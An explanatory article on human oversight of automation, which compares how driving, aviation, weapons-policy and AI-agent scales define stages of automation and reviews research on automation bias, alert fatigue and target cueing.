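# Human oversight as AI moves from perceiving to recommending to deciding

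## Four functions a machine can take over, and what overseeing them requires

Human oversight of automation means people supervise a machine and can notice when it is wrong, decide what to do, and change the outcome in time. Pilots oversee autopilots, nurses oversee infusion pumps, and programmers oversee AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

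In many fields, machines first informed people, then advised them, and later acted without waiting for them. A car may warn its driver of an obstacle, suggest a way round it, or brake by itself. Does human control weaken most when the machine moves from perceiving to judging, or at some other step? If a system has proved safe while it only informed or advised, is that evidence that it will be safe when it acts? Answering either question requires specifying exactly what the machine has taken over.

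### The four functions

The usual vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a person and a machine can share into four functions. Information acquisition means gathering and sorting data. Information analysis means working out from the data what is happening and what may happen next. Decision selection means choosing what to do, and action implementation means doing it. The stage of automation is the function the machine performs.

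A hospital system that monitors and treats a patient after surgery could perform all four functions. Its sensors detect a fall in blood pressure and display an alert (acquisition). Software combines the blood pressure with the patient's temperature, heart rate and laboratory results, and reports probable sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (analysis). It proposes antibiotics, fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels (selection). It then starts the infusion pump, which feeds the drug into a vein, and adjusts the rate as the blood pressure changes (implementation).

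Any of the four functions can fail while the others work. Suppose the patient is actually bleeding internally. The system may have left a falling red-cell count off the screen, in which case a doctor needs the missing lab value to catch the error. Or it may have displayed the count but mistaken the pattern for infection, and the doctor needs to be able to diagnose the patient independently. Another patient may have sepsis, as the system concluded, but be allergic to the antibiotic it proposes, which the doctor can catch by knowing the patient's history. Or the whole plan could be sound but the pump could deliver ten times the intended dose, and the doctor needs to check the pump.

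Perceiving covers acquisition and the simpler kinds of analysis. Recommending and deciding both belong to selection, but they differ in authority, the ability to make a decision without the other party's approval. Even a recommendation involves judgment. To propose the vessel-narrowing drug, the software has to choose one diagnosis over the others and weigh the drug's benefits against its side effects. The proposal gives the doctor a conclusion to accept or reject, rather than a fact to reason from, such as a blood pressure of 80 over 45. The diagnosis also involves judgment, so some analysis is perceiving and some is judging.

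### Stage and level

The level of automation is how much of a function the machine performs. Parasuraman and colleagues placed each function on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can have a different level for each function. A hospital could let software make every diagnosis and leave every treatment to its doctors, or it could have a doctor's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment.

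The best-known scale of levels is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a decision. Condensed, and applied to the choice of treatment, the steps are:

1. The doctor does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the possible treatments.
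3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the doctor approves.
6. It gives the doctor a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always informs the doctor afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the doctor only if the doctor asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the doctor.
10. It acts and takes no account of the doctor.

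Authority passes from the doctor to the machine between steps 5 and 6. If the doctor is called away, the patient goes untreated at step 5 but is treated at step 6. Researchers describe a person as in the loop if they approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if they take no part in individual actions. It is less clear which label fits steps 7 to 9, because a doctor who learns of a dose afterwards can intervene only if there is still time to undo its effects.

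The ten steps describe the choice and the action, but not what the computer did to the information beforehand. A doctor at step 1 may choose freely among treatments while relying on a chart that software has already filtered. This is a good reason to consider the stage and level of automation separately.

Some comparisons need to combine stage and level. The degree of automation does this by ranking a later stage or a higher level as more automation, and a meta-analysis has used it to pool experiments on very different machines. It cannot rank every pair of systems, however. A system that diagnoses fully automatically but gives no treatment advice has a higher level of automation, while one that only hints at a diagnosis but suggests a treatment reaches a later stage, so neither counts as more automated than the other. Official scales for cars, aircraft, weapons and AI agents use their own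 categories, which often don't match these stages and levels.

### What an overseer needs

A person can be assigned to any of these steps and still be unable to do anything useful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that must all hold for oversight to be effective. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and intentions that fit the role. A well-informed and conscientious doctor with a broken stop button has only what the paper calls a pseudo-option, a control that seems to make a difference but does not.

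*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into questions that an organisation can ask about its own oversight. For monitoring, the questions are whether the relevant signs are available and whether overseers notice them and interpret them correctly. For intervening, they are whether overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A narrower measure is the catch rate, the share of a machine's dangerous errors that the overseer stops before they do harm. Both papers offer conceptual frameworks, and neither measures a catch rate. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both papers, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

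To oversee the machine, the doctor on the ward needs to see the relevant facts and to have a standard independent of the machine for judging its output, time, skill, and the power and willingness to step in. When acquisition is automated, the main risk is that the doctor may not see the relevant facts. A competent doctor might suspect bleeding within a minute of seeing the red-cell count, but if the screen omits the count, nothing on it shows that anything is missing.

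Automating analysis puts the overseer's independent standard at risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend. The prediction anchors the judge, who becomes more likely to agree with it and to notice evidence that fits it. A doctor who sees a computer's diagnosis of sepsis before reading the chart is in much the same position. Making people think about a case for themselves before they decide partly counters this effect, but also makes them like the system less.

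When the machine also selects the treatment, doctors may become less willing to overrule it. A doctor who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful recommendation stand, a side effect of accountability that Sterz and colleagues consider plausible. When the machine also carries out the treatment, the doctor has little time or power to intervene, because the drug is already flowing while the doctor reads the chart. People risk losing skill at every stage, because they get less practice at whatever the machine does for them. These risks tend to add up, since a machine that selects treatments has usually gathered and analysed the data too.

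Much of the research concerns what happens to the overseer's attention. Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the task and of the machine, and what is likely to happen next. The doctor has it if they know that the pump is running, at what rate, and how the patient's pressure should respond over the next few minutes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency means checking a machine less because it has worked well for a long time. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is reliable, so complacency need not be laziness. But each uneventful week makes the next check seem less necessary, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey named the result "learned carelessness". Complacency often leads to automation bias, though a person can also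 follow wrong advice after studying it carefully.

Situation awareness can rise when the machine takes on more of the decision. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a dynamic control task in which participants had a lower workload and higher situation awareness when the machine selected among the options, although overall performance improved only slightly. Performance fell significantly when person and machine generated the options jointly, compared with either doing so alone. This is only one laboratory task, but the result is a reason not to assume that sharing a job is always safer than delegating it.

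### Bainbridge's argument

Skill may be the hardest of these requirements to preserve. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner. This loss of skill is especially harmful because operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Researchers now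 measure how well people do a task when the automation that had been doing it stops working, which they call return-to-manual performance.

Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge argued that people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She also noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

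Bainbridge's most awkward point is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions without an independent standard. The computer takes in more variables and works faster than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate in the first place, why should it prevail when the two disagree? Bainbridge called this kind of checking an impossible task. She proposed making the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

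To keep operators' skills from fading, she suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. Simulators can prepare people only in a general way for faults that nobody has foreseen. The most successful automation gives operators the least practice, so it may need the most spending on training.

A system that can be stopped simply and cheaply does not need a skilled person to rescue it, and Bainbridge was content for such a system to shut itself down. Her argument applies most strongly to systems that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

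She argued from earlier studies and industrial practice and reported no new experiment, but her argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review built on case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Gaube and colleagues extend the worry to AI. Their evidence includes a multicentre observational study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI in colonoscopy. An observational study cannot easily rule out other causes.

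### Where control can weaken

Filtering can weaken a person's control even when they still make every decision. Sterz and colleagues consider some preselection helpful, such as a tool that sets aside job applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so that the overseer has fewer cases to read. But if the tool sets a case aside by mistake, nobody reads that case.

When a machine gives advice, the person keeps authority over the decision but must assess the recommendation as well as the case. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. But the effect depends on the form of the advice. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the correct one, and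 a person chooses from the set only when it contains more than one answer. On certain tasks, restricting people to that set made the joint decisions more accurate.

Requiring a person to approve each action is a weaker control than it appears, even though nothing happens without consent. People who have to approve many mostly harmless actions pay less and less attention to them, a decline called approval fatigue. Gaube and colleagues also note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over critical scrutiny.

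Monitoring replaces the interruptions with tedium. Citing vigilance research by Mackworth (1950), Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The infusion pump may keep a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady by repeatedly raising the dose, so the reading will look normal until the drug can no longer make up for the lost blood.

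With alarms, people don't have to keep watching the machine, but someone has to notice when an alarm has failed, and many flashing lights can confuse more than they help. When an alarm works, it calls a doctor away from another patient. The doctor then has to find out what has happened, what the pump has been doing and what to change, in whatever time the failure allows.

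## How driving, aviation, weapons and AI agent scales define each stage

Driving, aviation, weapons policy and AI agent design use different criteria to define the stages of automation. In driving, the stages usually depend on who is performing the driving task. European aviation rules define them by who can overrule whom, and American weapons policy defines them by who selected the target. Designers of AI agents tend to start from the role left for the user. The boundaries between stages therefore fall in different places, and only the aviation scale has a separate step for a machine that recommends.

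### Driving: SAE levels 0 to 5

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its scale for cars, J3016, in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts systems by how they share the "dynamic driving task" with a person. That task is steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to events on it.

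| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | User, who must take over on request | Limited conditions |
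| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The fallback is whoever has to respond when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain.

A Level 1 system might hold a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. At Level 2 the system also steers, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to correct it at any moment. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over when the car alerts them, and the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, because the car can stop somewhere reasonably safe by itself, even if the passenger is asleep. Level 5 removes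 the limits on where and when the system can drive, but the person's role is the same as at Level 4.

None of J3016's six levels describes a system that recommends. The standard excludes systems that inform, alert or warn the driver, because they neither take over any driving nor change the driver's role. It also excludes route advice, because choosing a route is not part of the dynamic driving task, and automatic emergency braking, because its intervention is momentary rather than sustained. A car that warns its driver of an obstacle, suggests a way round it and brakes by itself can therefore still be at Level 0.

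Driving automation also hands over tasks in a different order from the usual progression from perceiving to deciding. At Levels 1 and 2, the system already acts many times a second, while the driver watches for problems. A Level 2 system must detect lane markings and other cars to steer, but the driver remains responsible for anything it misses. The system takes over the watching only at Level 3, which frees the driver from constant supervision.

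The levels describe the role a designer intended for the person, regardless of what that person does. J3016 gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and stops monitoring the road. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Similarly, a Level 2 label means that someone is supposed to be watching, but regulators need experiments and crash records to find out whether people do watch.

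A level also applies to the feature in use, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. People who call a vehicle "a Level 3 car" usually mean it has at least one Level 3 feature.

The 2021 edition of the scale kept the six-level framework, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). The main change, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), was clearer wording on the difference between levels 3 and 4. The edition also defined terms for people who support a vehicle remotely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the same scale jointly with SAE. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) now has the status "to be revised", so the wording may change again.

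### Aviation: EASA's levels and the end user's authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its scale on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. EASA published the scale in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance for companies that expect to seek approval for machine learning systems, and is not yet binding. An earlier research project, HARVIS, had separated automation that supports a person in a function from automation that performs the function itself. EASA then divided the second kind by how much oversight the person keeps.

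| Level | What the AI-based system does | End user's authority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: Human augmentation | Supports information acquisition and analysis | Full | Sorting incoming information, or predicting from it |
| 1B: Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend |
| 2A: Human-AI cooperation | Takes directed decisions and acts automatically | Full | Continuing an automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
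| 2B: Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single human pilot |
| 3A: Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with a safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones whose operator can end one flight after an alert |
| 3B: Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable | None given |

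The line between 1A and 1B separates informing from recommending. Software at 1A may organise data or forecast an aircraft's path, which already involves some judgment. Software at 1B helps the user choose among courses of action, whether it presents every option, a selection or a single suggestion. Sheridan and Verplank treated those as three separate steps.

The table lists the pilot's authority as "full" at 1A and 1B, and also at 2A, where the machine has begun to act. The entries for 1A and 1B are right about authority, since a pilot can ignore a suggested frequency. But formal authority bears on only one of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, power over the system. A pilot whose assessment has been anchored by the machine's suggestion, or who has no time to check it, has the same "full" authority as one who worked out the answer alone. The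 table would therefore show no loss of control at the step from informing to recommending, even if the loss were large.

The authority column does not measure human factors, but much of EASA's concept paper concerns them, including what explanations users need and when. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warned that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

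EASA's view that the pilot keeps full authority is harder to defend at Level 2A. At decision height, the point in the descent where the crew must either continue the landing or climb away, a 2A system can continue without the pilot's approval. EASA counts the pilot's authority as full because the pilot can monitor everything and still choose to climb away. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a machine that acts unless somebody stops it already has the authority. The disagreement matters most when the pilot is distracted, because the landing then goes ahead without any human decision.

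EASA draws the next boundary by whether the user can cross-check each decision. At 2A the user can check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B the user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions with what EASA calls "relative independence". It can also reassign tasks between itself and the pilot in real time. At 3A the user can override only selected decisions, when safety requires it and usually after an alert.

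AI gains authority to make decisions before accountability shifts away from the user. EASA holds the end user accountable throughout Level 2 and sees a need to rethink this only at Level 3. A pilot at Level 2B is therefore accountable for an operation in which the virtual co-pilot has made some of the decisions.

EASA's text is less clear about machines that act after a person approves. In the overview, the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but the detailed rules allow some automatic action at that level, which does not affect the classification. The same rules classify a system as 2A if it carries out a course of action the user chose. For example, EASA lists suggesting a radio frequency as 1B, but if the software then tunes the radio once the pilot accepts, the tuning could justify 2A. When in doubt, applicants are supposed to assume the higher level.

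A draft update, Proposed Issue 03, extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) announced the draft in June 2026, describing operations in which the end user is remote or absent, and invited comments until August 12. The scale that EASA presented at the September conference also has a Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information but has no direct interaction with an end user and no link to a decision. This new level separates background processing from information that a pilot or controller works with.

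mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent essay on EASA's draft, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring, imitating an attentive human. If the final text keeps delegated oversight, EASA will be using "oversight" for an arrangement with no human overseer. The arrangement may still be safe, for instance if the separate system is simple and reliable, but the safety case would rest on engineering rather than human control.

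### Weapons: who selects the target

American policy on autonomous weapons has fewer steps. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, divides weapons into two classes according to who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
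- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

A ship's defence against several incoming missiles is semi-autonomous if its computer tracks them and an officer chooses which to shoot down (in the loop). It is operator-supervised if the computer chooses and fires while the officer can halt it (on the loop). It is autonomous and unsupervised if the computer chooses and fires and the officer cannot halt it (out of the loop).

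Under the directive, a weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as operators keep control over the decision to select targets for engagement. The definition expressly allows such a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. It mentions prioritising only targets that someone has already selected, but its list of permitted functions is open-ended, so ranking candidates before selection also seems to be allowed on the same condition.

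Almost everything before and after the choice of target can therefore be automated without changing the weapon's class. An officer is operating a semi-autonomous weapon whether they find the target through binoculars or pick the top entry on a computer's list. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the directive specifies who completes decision selection but not how automated the other three functions can be. It also does not distinguish between informing the officer and recommending a target.

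An operator may also select a specific group of targets, so that one decision covers several strikes. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the missile's sensor will detect only what the operator selected, so the classification depends partly on how the crew uses the weapon.

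The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore appears to exclude a program that analyses intelligence and proposes targets but is not part of a weapon, even if its proposals shape every strike that follows. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, proposes to close this gap by updating the official definition so that the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, counts as a weapon system in its own right.

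A weapon's class affects how much review it needs. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. Several operator-supervised defences against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Speed is therefore one reason the department accepts less human control over individual shots, but supervised systems that select people as targets are not exempt.

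All these weapons, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires rigorous testing, clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules address some of what an overseer needs, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of targets one person may select in an hour.

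The definitions given here date from January 2023 and may soon change. CSIS reports that on June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline.

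These definitions are also only American. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international forums. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that even in the American debate, people "routinely" conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. It argues for tightening the existing definitions in the coming update rather than writing new ones.

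### AI agents: what is left for the user

AI agents have several competing scales. One, from 2025, defines five levels by the role that a user can take. Applied to a programmer whose agent is fixing a fault in a payment system, they work roughly like this:

1. As an operator, the programmer directs the work and calls on the agent for particular pieces, such as a single function.
2. As a collaborator, the programmer plans the repair with the agent, and each does part of it. Either can take over a task from the other.
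3. As a consultant, the programmer answers questions. The agent leads the work and asks for preferences or expert knowledge.
4. As an approver, the programmer hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something risky, such as altering customer records.
5. As an observer, the programmer can read the agent's log and press an emergency stop, but the agent asks for nothing.

The names describe the person's role, which makes level 3 easy to misread. In a hospital or a cockpit, a machine that advises leaves the decision to a professional, but at level 3 the person advises and the machine leads. The agent contacts the user for their knowledge at level 3 and for their consent at level 4, and a person can consent without contributing any knowledge. At level 5 the agent needs neither knowledge nor consent from the user.

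The scale has no separate step for an agent that only recommends. The level would be the same whether a programmer in the operator role asked for possible causes, a suggested repair or finished code. Experiments are needed to show how people behave in these roles, including how approval fatigue affects them.

The paper that introduces the scale treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and the environment it works in. A developer can put the same model in a product that requires a user's approval for every step or in one that requires none. The paper also suggests that "autonomy certificates" could govern how agents behave, alone and among other agents.

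*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out a well-known scale that measures capability rather than autonomy by comparing a system's performance with that of people. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper rates performance separately for narrow and general systems. It also has a separate scale for autonomy, because capability doesn't determine how independently a system operates. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman at its narrow task, yet a player can use it purely as an adviser, while a careless company could let a mediocre agent run without supervision.

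### One system of each kind on all four scales

The table below places a car feature, a cockpit aid, a weapon and a coding agent on every scale. Each system fits naturally on the scale for its own field. The other placements are analogies, and a few could reasonably be different.

| System | SAE driving level | EASA level | Directive 3000.09 | Agent user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car feature that steers and controls speed while the driver watches | 2 | 2A | Operator-supervised | 2: collaborator |
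| Cockpit software that suggests a radio frequency | 0, since advice does not count | 1B | No class, since it only advises | 1: operator |
| Weapon that finds and ranks possible targets, then homes in on the one an operator selects | 4, if selecting a target is like choosing a destination | 2A | Semi-autonomous | 4: approver |
| Coding agent that works alone while its user can read the log and stop it | 4 if it can stop safely by itself, otherwise 3 | 2B, or 3A if the user waits for alerts | Operator-supervised | 5: observer |

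The weapon's row varies the most across the scales. The weapon falls in the less autonomous of the Pentagon's classes because a person selects the target. On the user-role scale it is one step from the top, because the machine does most of the work and a person gives the final yes or no. It could even match Level 4 driving, since a passenger in a driverless taxi chooses where to go and J3016 does not count that choice as driving. For a weapon, the destination is the target, and choosing it is the most important decision, so a scale that leaves it out would be nearly useless to a military lawyer.

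The car and the coding agent are both analogous to the Pentagon's class of operator-supervised weapons, because a person could in principle stop either machine. But their overseers do very different things. A driver supervising a Level 2 feature has to watch continuously and may have a second or two to act, while the agent's user may look at the log once an hour.

### Do single ladders mislead?

The table's unevenness illustrates an old objection, that the functions people hand to machines vary independently, so a single number or class discards most of the information about how work is shared. Parasuraman and colleagues gave each function its own level for this reason. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further and recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. It wanted designers to specify which cognitive tasks and responsibilities belong to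 the person and which to the computer. Later that year the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which used fixed classes.

The objection is strongest where the discarded information matters for oversight. For example, two cockpit assistants might each suggest a diversion airport when the weather worsens. One shows the pilot all the weather reports, while the other filters out those it classifies as irrelevant. EASA would place both at level 1B because it gives a system the highest level that any of its functions reaches. But a pilot using the second assistant could have much more difficulty discovering that the suggestion is wrong. Similarly, the Pentagon's classes do not distinguish an operator who selects one target in an afternoon from one who selects fifty from a computer's list.

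Scales also suggest that each level includes everything below it and adds a little more. This can be wrong in driving, where a Level 0 car may have emergency brakes that act without anyone's consent. Designs that mix features of several levels also fit awkwardly. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a history of the standard, describes a struggle to accommodate hybrid visions of driving automation.

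Regulators can reply that they need a fixed class. Before a system exists or anyone has seen how pilots use it, an aviation authority has to tell the manufacturer what evidence to produce. EASA therefore assigns a fixed level based on the most the system can do, even if the crew switches to a mode that does less in flight. That level helps determine how much evidence the applicant must supply. The Pentagon similarly requires senior review of a weapon that has both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, unless another exemption applies. Four continuous ratings would describe either system better, but someone would still have to decide which combinations trigger a review.

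A fixed class is also harder to dispute. If the level depended on how attentive users turned out to be, a company could claim a lower one by promising better training. EASA tells applicants to consider the system's full capability and to assume the higher level when in doubt, which leaves less room to negotiate. EASA also warns that an applicant who divides the system into many small functions may end up with too high a level because of functions the user was never meant to oversee.

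The reply justifies having classes, but it doesn't show that these classes measure human control. EASA's method suggests regulators can have both classes and a way to examine human control. Before assigning a level, the applicant must list the end users, describe how tasks are split between them and the system, and break the system's functions down to the lowest level. Those documents already contain most of what critics of ladders want. An authority worried about a 1B adviser could use them to ask what the software filtered out before advising.

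Directive 3000.09 requires training, testing and a readable interface, whatever the system's class. But its senior review depends on whether the weapon counts as autonomous, and a developer can keep it out of that category as long as a person still selects the targets. The machine can do more of the finding and ranking, and present a longer list of targets, without the weapon being classed as autonomous.

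## When the machine selects what people see

Directive 3000.09 and EASA's scale both treat human control as intact when a machine only perceives. But people can act only on the information they receive, and software often selects that information.

Suppose a navy is searching a shipping channel for mines. An underwater vehicle's sonar records echoes from the seabed. Software discards the echoes it treats as noise, classifies the rest as rocks, debris or possible mines, and ranks the possible mines by how closely they match known types. An operator works down the list and decides where to send divers.

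The system can miss a mine at any of these steps. The sonar may not register one buried in silt, the filter may discard a weak echo, and the classifier may label a mine as a rock. The ranking may put it 80th when the operator has time to check only 50. In all four cases, the operator has full authority over the divers but sends them to the wrong places.

If the software lists a rock as a mine, the operator can look at the sonar image and reject it. But nothing on the list prompts the operator to look for a mine the software left out. To find it, the operator would have to search the raw scans, which is the work the software was meant to save.

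It is less clear whether people miss omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites published figures. In one study with planted errors, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and did no better with factual errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In both studies, reviewers missed about half of the omissions or more.

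### Why people ignore alerts, and why they stop looking

If there is a threat, a detector's alert is a hit and its silence is a miss. If there is no threat, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

Consider a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, in a setting where one case in 1,000 is a real threat. In 100,000 cases, it produces these results:

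| | Real threats | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are real. The detector rarely flags a harmless case, but there are so many harmless cases that false alarms outnumber real alerts by ten to one.

People who check ten false alarms for every real threat tend to take the next alert less seriously, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, including a simulated drone task in which people complied less with alerts when the system had a high false-alarm rate. Obvious mistakes are especially damaging to trust. In another experiment, people lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy targets,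 even though it was perfect on the hard ones.

The cases without an alert, in the table's bottom row, create the opposite problem. Only one of these 98,902 cases is a threat. An operator who checked one a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 206 working days to check them all, so it would be understandable if no one tried.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter, but it then misses more threats. Suppose it gives every case a score, and the scores for threats and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% then lowers the hit rate from 99% to about 82%. The detector now raises about 92 alerts, of which 82 are real, so people have good reason to trust it. But it misses 18 threats instead of one, and these are among the cases people have least reason to check.

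Rare targets make this worse. In research cited by Smith and colleagues, people gave up searching for them sooner. Smith and colleagues also describe "satisfaction of search", in which people stop looking once they have found one target, and note that a cue may lead an operator to assume the system has found everything.

But falling trust does not always change what people do. Smith and colleagues had 36 trained military personnel search sonar scans for mine-like objects in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, a system circled possible targets. With this help, detection held steady as the participants tired, although they trusted the system less and their confidence predicted their accuracy less well. The system's hit and false-alarm rates are secret, so this result is hard to compare with the arithmetic above.

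### What happens to targets the system does not mark

Experiments on target cueing, in which a display points to likely targets, have measured how well people find the targets it doesn't point to. In *Head Up versus Head Down* (2003), Yeh, Merlo and colleagues ran two experiments in which people looked for hidden targets while doing a monitoring task. The cues appeared either on a handheld screen or on a helmet-mounted display, which overlays symbols on the wearer's view. When the display showed little else, people did better on cued targets with the helmet than with the handheld screen, even if the cues were imprecise, but no better on uncued ones. Irrelevant information on the helmet display made targets harder to detect.

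That comparison was between two ways of showing cues. An earlier experiment better measures how a cue affects detection of an unmarked target nearby. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) seated 16 people, half of them military, in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls. The participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed to every tank and half the mines, but never to a soldier.

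In 10% of trials the scene also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. The display never cued it. The researchers gave it more contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else. Participants found the device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank.

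The arrows helped participants find cued mines much faster than uncued ones, with no significant difference in accuracy. They pointed to real targets, so the display did harm without giving any wrong information. But participants could report only one object per trial, while a real scout could keep looking, so some of the 19-point gap may come from people who reported the tank and moved on.

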